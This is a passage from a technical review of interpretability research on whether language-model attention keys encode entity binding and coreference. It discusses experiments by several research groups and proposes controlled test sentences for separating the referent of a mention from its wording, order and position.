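| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.879 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.701 | 0.476 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.648 | 0.454 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.573 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.558 | 0.477 |

Of the 22 models, 20 had matching scores reliably above 0.60, and the two Gemma models had the lowest scores. So in most models, records about the same thing have more similar keys than records about different things.

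### How far shared words explain the matches

Shared words could explain this result without any representation of the entity. In these texts, all records about the same entity and attribute contain the same two candidate values, one affirmed and one rejected. For example, one record might read "The Heron deadline is Friday, not Monday" and another "The Heron deadline is Monday, not Friday". Every word in one record also appears in the other, and the formula searches for such matches.

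Suppose the best match for a token has a cosine similarity of 0.9 if the other record contains the same word and 0.5 if it doesn't. Two records with the same words then score 0.9, and two records that share 70% of their words score 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If same-entity pairs always shared more words than other pairs, the AUC would be 1, even though the keys in this example encode only wording.

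Zhou and colleagues report an AUC of 0.579 for a baseline that uses only text similarity, but that baseline is for recognising replacement. For that task, they balanced the wording by swapping which value was current while keeping the same words. We therefore can't infer from it how well text similarity would match records about the same entity, where the wording isn't balanced in this way.

Position may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues call the comparison position-matched because both records start at position 0, but a token's best match can be anywhere in the other record. The keys include positional rotation, so the same word scores higher if it is in the same place in both records. This favors records with the same sentence structure.

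Another limit is that the model processes the two records separately, so it cannot link a description in one to a person introduced in the other, as it would have to with "Ruth" and "the pilot". Any match must come from the wording, the similar contexts, or what the model learned about a name in training.

A larger set of 5,328 pairs is more suggestive because some of its records use different aliases. Each model was tested on two groups of texts, presumably with the same kind of key similarity, and the weaker AUC for matching ranged from 0.726 to 0.997 across nine models. The text-similarity baseline again covers replacement, not matching.

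Text similarity detected replacement perfectly when the aliases were the same, but no better than chance when they differed. Scoring the matches separately for pairs with different aliases would therefore show much better how much keys capture beyond wording. It still wouldn't be a full lexical control, since the records could share other words.

### What later tokens inherit from earlier text

When a model processes two records in one text, the cache of the later record can contain information about the earlier one. Zhou and colleagues tested this with records that mention the same two values but differ in which one they affirm. They trained simple classifiers to tell whether the second record confirms or reverses the first, and evaluated them on new entities, values and sentence templates.

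For Qwen3.8-27B, a classifier that used the second record's keys and values from a run on both records in order reached an AUC of 0.862. A classifier that used keys and values from separate runs reached only 0.514. The result varied a lot between models; for Gemma 4 31B, the classifier based on the joint run reached only 0.508. Because each classifier used keys and values together, we can't tell how much of the information was in the keys.

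The failure of the classifiers based on separate runs has a simple explanation that also matters for coreference. They were linear, so they gave each record a score and added the two. Let f be the score for the first record and g the score for the second, and suppose each affirms either Monday or Friday. The two cases in which the records agree have a total score of

f(Mon) + g(Mon) + f(Fri) + g(Fri),

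and the two cases in which they disagree have a total of

f(Mon) + g(Fri) + f(Fri) + g(Mon).

These totals are identical, so no choice of f and g can give agreement a higher average score. Coreference is also a property of a pair of mentions, and a method that scores each key separately would miss it for the same reason.

Zhou and colleagues then also gave the classifiers the differences and products of the two records' features. The AUC stayed between 0.493 and 0.514 in the three models they tested. They had first used a random projection to reduce each record's vector from 8,192 numbers to 64, which may have discarded information the classifiers needed.

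Another experiment in the same paper shows that information inherited from earlier text can affect a model's answers. In one example, the text first states that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. A later update names Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar, as the creator. The model must then say who employed the creator according to the original records.

The researchers hid the outdated record about the creator so that no token in the question or answer could attend to it. For the later text, they compared the keys and values the model had computed while the record was visible with those it recomputed at the same positions with the record hidden. The table gives the percentage of 600 historical questions that each model answered correctly.

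| Model | Later keys and values kept | Later keys and values recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | 44.8 |

The drop shows that later tokens had stored information about the hidden record that helped the models answer. In another version, the researchers removed the hidden tokens from the cache and rotated the later keys to fit their new positions. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most, so moving the tokens can't explain the losses.

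This is some evidence for the hypothesis, which requires keys to contain information from earlier text. But the experiment replaced keys and values together, so the effect may come from the values rather than the keys. A model could also store a relation such as "Mignola created Abe Sapien" at later tokens without making the keys of coreferring mentions similar.

### Differences between keys that don't matter

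Keys can be far apart and still get equal scores, as an earlier example showed, and even a difference in scores may not matter. Wynrow and Sharkey point out that much of the variation in attention scores is among scores so low that the softmax turns them into almost nothing. Suppose a query's scores for three tokens are 10, 0 and −5. The last two tokens each get less than 0.005% of the attention. If the third token's score rose from −5 to 0 because its key changed, the key might have moved a long way in key space, but the head's output would hardly change.

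They therefore trained their features to reproduce the attention weights of GPT-2 small, not to reconstruct the keys and queries as accurately as possible. They started with 2,400 key features and 2,400 query features in each of three layers. In layer 10, only 466 key and 270 query features remained in use after training. They could remove over 99.9% of the roughly 69 million combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head without losing much accuracy.

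Wynrow and Sharkey think their training was probably not optimal, so these numbers may exaggerate how simple attention is. But if the numbers are even roughly right, most of the ways two keys can differ may have no effect on what the head does, and a plain distance between keys would count them all.

Vectors can also be close for no useful reason. Wynrow and Sharkey suggest that a model might "pack" queries and keys that never occur together into similar directions to save space, since a high score between them would do no harm. They didn't test this conjecture, and it concerns similarity between a query and a key, not between two keys.

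A similar problem affects comparisons between pairs of keys. The softmax only compares tokens within one text, so if one word occurs only in recipes and another only in court rulings, giving them nearly the same key does no harm. It is therefore safer to measure distances between mentions in the same text. The two versions of the Ruth and Clara example allow this, because the distance between "Ruth" and "she" is measured within each version and the two distances are then compared. The similarity scores for separately processed records are less safe because they compare keys from different texts.

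### A comparison with vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Does object binding naturally emerge in large pretrained vision transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) ask a question similar to the one about language models, namely whether a vision transformer represents that two patches belong to the same object. According to Lee and colleagues, the study uses bilinear probes to examine how vision models bind tokens that belong to the same entity.

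A bilinear probe scores a pair of vectors x_a and x_b as x_a B x_bᵀ, where B is a matrix learned from labelled examples. An attention score before scaling and rotation has the same form, with M = W_Q W_Kᵀ in place of B. Unlike the additive classifiers above, a bilinear probe can detect a relation between two vectors. But a high score doesn't require the vectors to be close, as in the earlier example of "Maria" and "she". If the probe succeeds, same-entity information is available in a form that an attention head could use, which is a weaker claim than clustering.

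The rival explanations also apply to images, because patches of the same object tend to be adjacent and to have similar colours and textures. The visual counterpart of a lexical control would be a picture of two identical cars, where a patch from one car's door looks just like a patch from the other's.

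## Experiments that alter the links between entities and their attributes

Measurements can show what information a model's vectors contain, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers have tested whether models use information about binding, the link between an entity and an attribute that a text gives it, by editing vectors inside the model. If an edit makes the model answer that Alice lives in Bob's city, the edited vectors affect how the model links people to cities. Most of these experiments edit hidden states, which changes queries, keys and values together. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) edits keys alone, so its results are the most relevant to key space.

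### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts about where two people live. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, called a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" have ID 0, while "Bob" and "Thailand" have ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's ID.

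They also propose that the hidden state of "France" is a sum of two vectors, one for France and one for ID 0. If so, adding the right vector should change the ID and leave the country alone. They tested this on LLaMA-30B as follows:

1. Over 500 sampled texts with varying names and countries, average the hidden states of the first country and those of the second.
2. Subtract the first average from the second. The countries vary at random, so their vectors average out, and what remains is the difference between ID 1 and ID 0.
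3. In a new text, add this difference to the hidden states of the first country and subtract it from those of the second. Keep the hidden states of the other tokens in the text fixed.
4. Ask about each person and check whether the answer still fits the original text.

They did the same for the people's names. The table gives the accuracy according to the original text.

| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
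|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Editing either the countries or the people reversed nearly all the answers, but editing both restored them, because "Alice" and "France" then shared an ID again, though a different one from before. Random vectors had almost no effect, so the edit's direction matters, not only its size.

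The vectors also carry over between topics. In texts with three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 when the ID differences were estimated from the same kind of text and 0.80 when they were estimated from texts about people's favourite foods, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The mechanism isn't universal, though. On a multiple-choice task, a different model, Tulu-13B, seemed to store the link between a label and its option directly, without a shared ID.

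Feng and Steinhardt checked whether the IDs were just positions. Because rotary position embedding acts inside the attention heads, they could change a token's apparent position without changing its hidden state. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people hardly affected the answers. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person it belonged to.

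This rules out the model finding the right country only by its distance in tokens. It doesn't rule out the model using an order index, because ID 0 always belonged to the first pair and ID 1 to the second. A vector in the hidden state that meant "first" or "second" would remain when the apparent position changed and would also carry over from countries to food.

### Is the ID an order index?

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looked for order index directly. Its texts put seven objects in seven boxes and end with the start of an answer, such as "Box Z contains the". The researchers applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of the box label in this last phrase to find the directions in which they varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2 7B, the first direction sorted the boxes by their order in the list.

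They then moved the hidden state along this direction in equal steps. In one text, Box Z came first and contained the coffee. The next objects were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. After one to six steps, the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat" respectively. Its answer moved down the list as the edit got larger, except that the third step repeated "map" instead of giving "coat".

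Two further tests distinguish order from position and from binding. In one, Dai and colleagues changed the positions by putting filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list. The value along the main direction correlated strongly with order but hardly at all with the length of the filler.

One experiment removed the binding by rewriting the texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes. One version mentions an apple, says that Box E is somewhere else, and describes a bell and Box F as scattered around. The order values of each object and the box mentioned with it were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The direction therefore mainly encodes when something appears in the text, whether or not the text links it to anything.

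This result makes order index a more serious rival explanation for clustering by entity. The edited label is the second "Z" in the text, but its hidden state encodes where Box Z came in the order in which the boxes were first introduced. The model must have moved this information from the first mention to the second. If keys preserve it, two mentions of the same box could have similar keys because both encode "first box". In this test, the repeated letter "Z" could have guided the transfer.

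Dai and colleagues analysed only the box label in the final phrase, not the labels in the list. Their edits change what the model looks up when it answers, so they don't show how the keys of the listed boxes encode order. The directions that Lee and colleagues found in the keys of box labels suggest that such keys can encode order too.

### Lookbacks

To find the right answer, the model must match a later token to an earlier one. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) call this mechanism a lookback in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. As Oh and Demberg describe it, the later token has a pointer, the earlier token has a matching address, and the model attends to the earlier token and reads the information stored there (the payload).

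In a single attention head, the pointer affects the query, the address affects the key, and the value carries the payload. So a lookback requires keys that contain information about which entity or pair a token belongs to. As in the earlier example of "Maria" and "she", the keys of the two tokens needn't be similar.

### Three ways to find the answer

Most studies of binding used short lists, and they found that models retrieve an item mainly by the place of its group in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups. They distinguish three mechanisms:

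- The positional mechanism looks for a group by its place in the list, such as the second group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model picked up earlier.

To tell them apart, they copied the hidden state of the last token from one run into another. For example, they could copy it from "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" into "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

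The answer to the second text is in the second group, so copying a position should produce "jam", the second item in the receiving text. Copying the word "Ann" should produce "ale", what Ann loves in that text. Copying a pointer to "pie" should produce "pie".

"Pie" is also the finished answer to the second text, so the last result could just mean that the patch copied the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" with "cod", which doesn't occur in the receiving text. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. In the earlier layer, the hidden state seems to have contained a pointer with no target in the receiving text.

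The reflexive mechanism is necessary because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state and key of "Tim" can't contain any information about tea, because the model processes "Tim" first. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to attend to the word "tea", where it can store a pointer back to Tim, rather than look for a name whose key encodes tea.

### How reliance on position changes with more entities

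Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of these models on all ten of their tasks. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that position would pick, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise.

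The researchers varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 for two of the models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the number of groups grew, the models relied less on position for the middle ones. To control for text length, the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of 20 groups. The trend remained much the same, which suggests that the number of entities matters more than the length of the text. Classifiers trained on the hidden states also distinguished the middle groups less accurately as the lists grew.

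They also built a formula that predicts the model's answers after a patch by adding up the three mechanisms. The table compares versions of this formula on Gemma-2-2B, using lists of 20 groups with three items each. A similarity of 1 means that the predicted and actual probabilities are identical. Separate columns cover questions whose answer is the first, middle or last item of its group.

| Formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
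|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred positional only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact positional only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A formula that always picks the exact position does worse than one that treats all groups as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue from this that models don't retrieve entities purely by position. But much of the formula's failure comes from assuming an exact position, because a blurred positional signal alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84. Position still matters a great deal in long lists, although it can't account for the answers by itself.

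These results mean that order index can confound a test of coreference most when the text is short. If a text mentions only Ruth and Clara, the model can encode "first" and "second" very clearly. In a text with 20 people, it would encode "ninth" and "tenth" less distinctly, so order would explain less of any difference between those two people's keys.

### Does a later mention read from an earlier one?

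For two mentions to have similar keys because they refer to the same entity, the later one must get information from the earlier one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested something close to this in Gemma-2-2B by blocking attention between selected tokens.

One experiment gave a model texts like "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q", followed by questions like "Which box is the ball in?" It stopped the "ball" in the question from attending to any of the objects or boxes in the list, at every layer. The model still answered 90% of such questions correctly. The word "ball" was enough for later tokens to find the right box, so its second mention didn't need information from its first.

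Questions like "What is in Box Q?", where the answer comes before the box, gave a very different result. The second "Q" had to get the pointer to the ball from the first "Q". When the researchers blocked attention to the first "Q" and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, accuracy fell to 6%.

So information sometimes moves from an earlier mention of an entity to a later one, and the answer can depend on this transfer. But the questions about the ball show that a correct answer doesn't prove the transfer happened. Both kinds of question also repeat the word they ask about, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same transfer would happen between "Ruth" and "she".

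### Editing the keys

Oh and Demberg's texts also put objects in boxes, but they include a change. In one example, Box R starts with a rabbit, Box S with a sock and Box T with a toy. The prompt continues with an instruction to swap the contents of Box R and Box S and a question about what is in Box R, and it ends with "Answer:".

The correct answer is "sock". Box R and "rabbit" have binding ID 0, Box S and "sock" have ID 1, and Box T and "toy" have ID 2. To answer, the model must start with the ID of Box R, use the swap to get from 0 to 1, and retrieve the object with ID 1.

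Oh and Demberg first searched for the heads that mattered for this task. In Gemma-2 9B, a set of 38 of the 672 heads achieved an accuracy of 0.89 when they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. Seventeen of the heads in this set helped select the place from which the model retrieves the object. When Oh and Demberg replaced these 17 heads' attention patterns with those from a text whose answer had ID 0, the model shifted strongly towards "rabbit". These are the heads whose queries and keys they edited.

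For each of these heads, they did the following:

1. They ran 100 prompts with randomly chosen words. They recorded the keys of the box labels and objects, and the query at the colon after "Answer".
2. For each ID, they averaged the keys of all the box labels and objects with that ID. This gave a mean key μ(0) for ID 0, μ(1) for ID 1, and so on. They also averaged the queries from all the prompts whose answer had a given ID.
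3. They subtracted the mean keys to get the shift from ID i to ID j, which is μ(j) − μ(i). They did the same for the queries.
4. In new prompts whose answer had ID i, they added the key shift to the keys with ID i and subtracted it from the keys with ID j. In effect, the two groups exchanged IDs.

Averaging keys over random words helps separate the effect of the ID from that of the word. For example, suppose the first entry of a key encodes the ID and the second encodes the word. Two keys with ID 0 are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two keys with ID 1 are (3, 2) and (3, −2). The means are (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the shift from ID 0 to ID 1 is (2, 0). Adding this shift to (1, 5) gives (3, 5), which changes the ID but not the word.

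To measure the effect on attention, Oh and Demberg computed the change in the logarithm of the ratio of total attention on tokens with ID j to total attention on tokens with ID i. A positive number means attention moved towards the wrong ID. They also computed the change in the model's preference for the wrong object over the right one, measured as the difference between the two objects' logits (the scores of possible next tokens before the softmax). The table shows the averages over 300 prompts.

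| Edit | Gemma-2 9B, attention | Gemma-2 9B, answer | Llama-3.1 8B, attention | Llama-3.1 8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 1.59 | −0.02 |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 0.78 | 2.70 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |

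In Gemma-2 9B, a change of 2.08 means that the ratio typically grew about eightfold (e^2.08 ≈ 8). In Llama-3.1 8B, editing the keys roughly tripled it. Both edits had much larger effects than a random edit of the same size, and both changed the answer. This is direct evidence that the keys of context tokens contain information that distinguishes one box and its object from another, and that attention depends on that information.

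The boxes' keys and the objects' keys seem to have different uses. Shifting only the boxes' keys moved attention but left the answer almost unchanged in both models, while shifting only the objects' keys changed both attention and the answer. This makes sense if the model reads the answer from the object, since extra attention to the box "R" would not supply the word "rabbit".

### What it means when the edits cancel

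If a head matches the ID in its query with the ID in the keys, swapping the IDs in both should leave its attention scores unchanged. Suppose the first token's key is (1, 0) for ID 0, the second token's key is (0, 1) for ID 1, and the query for ID 0 is (4, 0). The scores are 4 for the first token and 0 for the second. Changing the query to (0, 4) reverses the scores, and so does exchanging the keys. Doing both gives 4 and 0 again.

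Attention in Gemma-2 9B behaved this way. Either edit alone had a large effect, but together they changed the ratio by −0.12, about as much as a random direction did. The edits cancelled less completely in the answers, where their combined effect was still 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random direction.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the query edit had barely more effect on attention than a random direction (0.18 compared with 0.17), so it didn't cancel the key edit. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry binding information mainly in their keys.

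The combined edit is weaker evidence than it seems, because its result follows almost entirely from the other two. In a head with one token for each ID, the logarithm of the attention ratio is the difference between the two scores. Leaving out the scaling, let q be the query, k_i and k_j the keys, a the query shift and b the key shift.

- Shifting the query changes the difference by a · (k_j − k_i). This is a · b on average, because b is the average difference between the keys.
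- Shifting the keys changes it by −2q · b, since one key gains b and the other loses it.
- Shifting both changes it by a · (k_j − k_i) − 2q · b − 2a · b. On average, this is the effect of the key edit minus the effect of the query edit.

The real heads have several tokens per ID, so the rule is only approximate, but it fits all four models that Oh and Demberg tested:

| Model | Key effect minus query effect | Measured effect of both edits |
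|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.58 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The edits therefore cancel whenever their separate effects are about equal. In Gemma-3 12B, both effects were small (0.26 for the query and 0.29 for the keys), so the cancellation there is weak evidence.

The difference between the families is therefore that the query edit works in Gemma-2 9B and fails in the Llama models. Llama's queries must still matter. The question comes after the list of boxes, so the causal mask prevents it from affecting the keys in the list. If a head attends to different boxes for different questions, its queries must differ.

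Llama's queries may select a box by its letter instead of its ID, in which case averaging over random letters would remove the relevant information. They could also encode the ID in a way that a difference between averages doesn't capture, a limitation that Oh and Demberg acknowledge. Or the heads may attend more to one place in the list regardless of the question. Exchanging the keys would then move attention away from the right answer if most of the answers were in that place, but Oh and Demberg don't report how often the answer was in each place.

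### ID, order and position in the same template

In these prompts, the binding ID always matches the order in the list. The first box and its object have ID 0, the second have ID 1, and the third have ID 2, so a mean key for "ID 1" is also a mean key for "second in the list". The edits would have the same effects if the keys encoded only order.

ID is also correlated with absolute position. All the sentences in the list have the same form and each object is a single token, so "Box S contains the sock" starts about six tokens after "Box R contains the rabbit" in every prompt. Using random words doesn't separate ID from position, because averaging removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.

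This is a particular problem if Oh and Demberg averaged the keys after rotary position embedding had rotated them. They don't mention undoing the rotation, and their formula for attention multiplies queries and keys directly, which would fit rotated keys but doesn't prove they used them. In the earlier example with 64 pairs of entries, rotation alone reduced the cosine similarity of two identical keys to 0.74 at a distance of 6 tokens. The difference between two mean keys could therefore come partly from rotation. Comparing the edit with a random direction doesn't rule this out, because a shift in position is a specific direction that attention heads respond to.

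Dai and colleagues used filler phrases, and Feng and Steinhardt changed apparent positions. Their results make it less likely that position explains everything, but both experiments studied hidden states rather than keys, and used other models. The obvious control for the keys would be to put sentences of varying length between the boxes and check whether shifts estimated from one spacing still work with another. This would separate the ID from position but not from order.

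### Do models update entities as they read?

Characters change over the course of a story, so we might expect the keys of later mentions to reflect each character's latest state. The keys of earlier mentions can't, because the causal mask prevents the model from revising them. In the swap task, Oh and Demberg found that patching hidden states at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect than patching them at the end of the sentence describing the swap. They concluded that the model works out the new contents mainly when it answers.

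In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from longer texts, in which objects are put into boxes, removed and moved between them. They trained probes on the hidden state of the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. For objects mentioned in the text, probes trained to identify the box containing each object had an accuracy below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Probes trained only to tell whether an object was in the box that the question was about reached almost 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.

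The model therefore doesn't seem to carry a full, easily readable list of contents to the end of the text. Tang and colleagues argue that it gathers the relevant information from several earlier places at once, when the text indicates which box matters. If models treat people the same way, the key of "she" might identify Ruth without containing everything that has happened to her. The model might also compute some links between mentions only when they are needed, in which case the keys of those mentions would show no sign of coreference.

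Tang and colleagues also found that when an object leaves a box, the model marks the object's word in the "remove" instruction, which makes the object less likely as an answer. Erasing the mark at the object's token often restored the object as an answer, but erasing it at the box's token did not. They inferred that the model was removing the object from every box, and predicted three kinds of mistakes. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

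| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never contained it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The two pills are a good lexical control because they are different objects with the same name. Removing one shouldn't affect the other, but CodeLlama-13B left out the remaining pill in more than half of the cases, and the larger model did so in about a quarter. Information that should belong to one entity can thus attach to a word that also refers to another. These experiments used hidden states, so they don't show how similar the two pills' keys are, but a test of key space should include different objects that share a name.

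### Why a shared binding code is not coreference

"Alice" and "France" have the same binding ID but refer to different things. In a key space that grouped tokens by binding ID, "Alice" would be closer to "France" than to "Bob". Such a cluster would contain the tokens for a person and the facts about her, whereas coreference is a relation between different mentions of the same person.

Nor does a shared ID guarantee that two keys are close. In Feng and Steinhardt's formula, the vector for ID 0 can be different for people and for countries. Oh and Demberg average the keys of boxes and objects together, which can hide a large distance between them. Suppose a head computes these keys:

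| Token | ID | Key |
|---|---|---|
| "R" | 0 | (5, 1) |
| "rabbit" | 0 | (−5, 1) |
| "S" | 1 | (5, −1) |
| "sock" | 1 | (−5, −1) |

The mean keys are (0, 1) for ID 0 and (0, −1) for ID 1. Adding and subtracting the difference between these means exchanges the IDs perfectly. But the key for "R" is 10 away from the key for "rabbit", which has the same ID, and 2 away from the key for "S", which has a different one. An edit can therefore change the model's answers even when the keys don't cluster by ID. None of these experiments measured the distances between keys.

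Binding could still help produce coreference. In "Ruth is a pilot and Clara is a mechanic. The pilot was tired", the first "pilot" may have the same ID as "Ruth". The model could use the repeated word to match the second "pilot" to the first and copy the ID across. The second "pilot" might then have a key similar to that of "Ruth", although the two mentions share no words. That would be a real link between two mentions of Ruth, even if the ID encoded only that she was the first person in the text.

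No such shortcut exists for "she", which repeats nothing from the first sentence. All five studies name their entities with fixed words or labels, and questions that refer back to an entity repeat its label. The evidence that a later mention takes on information from an earlier one, as when the second "Z" takes on the order index of the first, therefore comes from pairs with the same wording. The Ruth text also helps distinguish binding from coreference. "The pilot" in the second sentence is a mention of Ruth, but "a pilot" in the first is not. A head that groups tokens by binding ID could place "Ruth" equally close to both.

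## Building test texts that separate reference from wording and position

To test whether keys cluster by referent, we need texts in which a mention's referent changes while its wording and position stay the same. Short invented texts are best for this because the experimenter controls every word. Matched pairs from natural text can then show whether a result holds outside a template.

### One item in two versions

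Like the earlier text about Ruth and Clara, this item works by swapping two jobs:

- Version 1: "Ruth is the pilot and Anna is the surgeon. The pilot arrived."
- Version 2: "Ruth is the surgeon and Anna is the pilot. The pilot arrived."

If every word and full stop is one token, then in both versions "Ruth" is token 1, "Anna" is token 6 and the later "pilot" is token 12. The later "pilot" refers to Ruth in version 1 and to Anna in version 2.

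As before, the first "pilot" is not one of the mentions to compare, because it only describes the subject of its clause. The annotation rules of OntoNotes, the corpus behind the CoNLL-2012 data, treat even a definite phrase this way, such as "the largest city in China" in "Shanghai is the largest city in China" (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012, *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task*).

The versions first differ at token 4, so the key of "Ruth" is again identical in both, and any change in its similarity to the later "pilot" must come from the key of "pilot". Let s be a measure of similarity between two keys in one head, and let p₁ and p₂ be the keys of the later "pilot" in versions 1 and 2. The contrast for Ruth is

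Δ_Ruth = s(Ruth, p₁) − s(Ruth, p₂),

and the mirror contrast for Anna is

Δ_Anna = s(Anna₂, p₂) − s(Anna₁, p₁).

The hypothesis predicts that both are positive on average over many items. It is worth averaging the two because the versions also differ in a way that has nothing to do with the names. The first "pilot" is 8 tokens before the later one in version 1 but only 3 tokens before it in version 2. Suppose this makes p₂ more similar to every name by 0.15, while a shared referent adds 0.10:

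| Pair | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth" and later "pilot" | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| "Anna" and later "pilot" | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Here Δ_Ruth is −0.05 and Δ_Anna is 0.25. Their mean, 0.10, equals the effect of the shared referent, although Δ_Ruth alone has the wrong sign.

Anna's key has two subscripts because it can differ between the versions. "Anna" comes after the first job, so in version 1 her key may contain some information about "pilot" from Ruth's clause. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a person's tokens can carry information about the previous person. Any information about "pilot" in Anna's key would make it more similar to the key of the later "pilot" in version 1, where Ruth is the pilot, and hide a real effect.

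Naming both people before giving either a job solves this problem: "At noon, Ruth and Anna met. Ruth is the pilot and Anna is the surgeon. The pilot arrived." The first mentions of both women have the same keys in both versions. Starting with "At noon" also keeps "Ruth" out of the first position, where keys can be unusual. "Ruth and Anna" does introduce the pair as a possible referent. Dang and colleagues found that models favour plural pronouns more after two names joined by "and" than after two joined by "with". But the phrase is the same in both versions, so it can't by itself cause a difference between them.

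### What the item leaves open

A positive contrast could still have other causes, and the table lists a condition that addresses each one. Every added text also needs a second version with the jobs or activities swapped.

| Other explanation | Condition | Result expected if keys track the referent |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the first "pilot" | "Ruth flies planes and Anna treats patients. The pilot arrived." | The contrast remains without a repeated word |
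| Order of the job clauses | "Ruth and Anna met. Anna is the pilot and Ruth is the surgeon. The pilot arrived." | "Pilot" moves towards "Anna", although her name came second |
| Order of introduction | Compare "pilot" with the first person in an unrelated text | "Pilot" is closer to the person in its own text |
| Copying of the name | "One Ruth is the pilot and another Ruth is the surgeon. The pilot arrived." | The contrast remains when both people have the same name |
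| Gender, number or animacy | Use two individual people of the same gender | The contrast remains |
| Grammatical role | Make both names subjects, as above, or both objects: "The crew made Ruth the pilot and Anna the surgeon." | The contrast is similar in both cases |
| Recency | End half of the texts with "The surgeon arrived" | The contrast doesn't depend on which job came last |

Controlling for recency takes only a small addition because the names stay in place. In the basic item, the later "pilot" is 11 tokens from "Ruth" and 6 from "Anna" in both versions, so a general preference for the nearer name cancels out. The distance to the first mention of the job changes between versions, but asking about the surgeon in half of the texts balances this.

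The two entities in each test item should be of the same type. Lepori and McCoy studied verbs with sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and "The cars by the doctors are ugly". The two nouns in a sentence always had the same grammatical number, but one could be animate and the other inanimate. Any noun could fill either place, so this difference balances out over the whole set, but it would still affect each individual comparison of keys. Using two women's names avoids this problem.

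### Copying from a repeated word

As with the binding IDs discussed earlier, the model could match the later "pilot" to the first by the word itself and copy information about Ruth from the first to the later one. This effect would occur only when a description repeats a word.

People don't need the repetition. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, give the example "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl …", where most readers take the girl to be Sue. A similar text can serve as a test item if a single verb changes the referent:

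- "Mary bullied Sue. The cruel girl left."
- "Mary feared Sue. The cruel girl left."

"The cruel girl" most naturally refers to Mary in the first text and Sue in the second. The key of "Mary" is the same in both texts, and so are the wording and position of the later phrase. Neither "cruel" nor "girl" occurs earlier, so the model can't link the phrase to a name by matching words. The two names have different grammatical roles, so this item should supplement the one about jobs rather than replace it.

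### Order of introduction

Order is harder to rule out, because the pilot is the first person mentioned in version 1 and the second in version 2, just as in the earlier text about Ruth and Clara. Swapping the names doesn't help, because the pilot is still the first person mentioned in "Anna is the pilot and Ruth is the surgeon".

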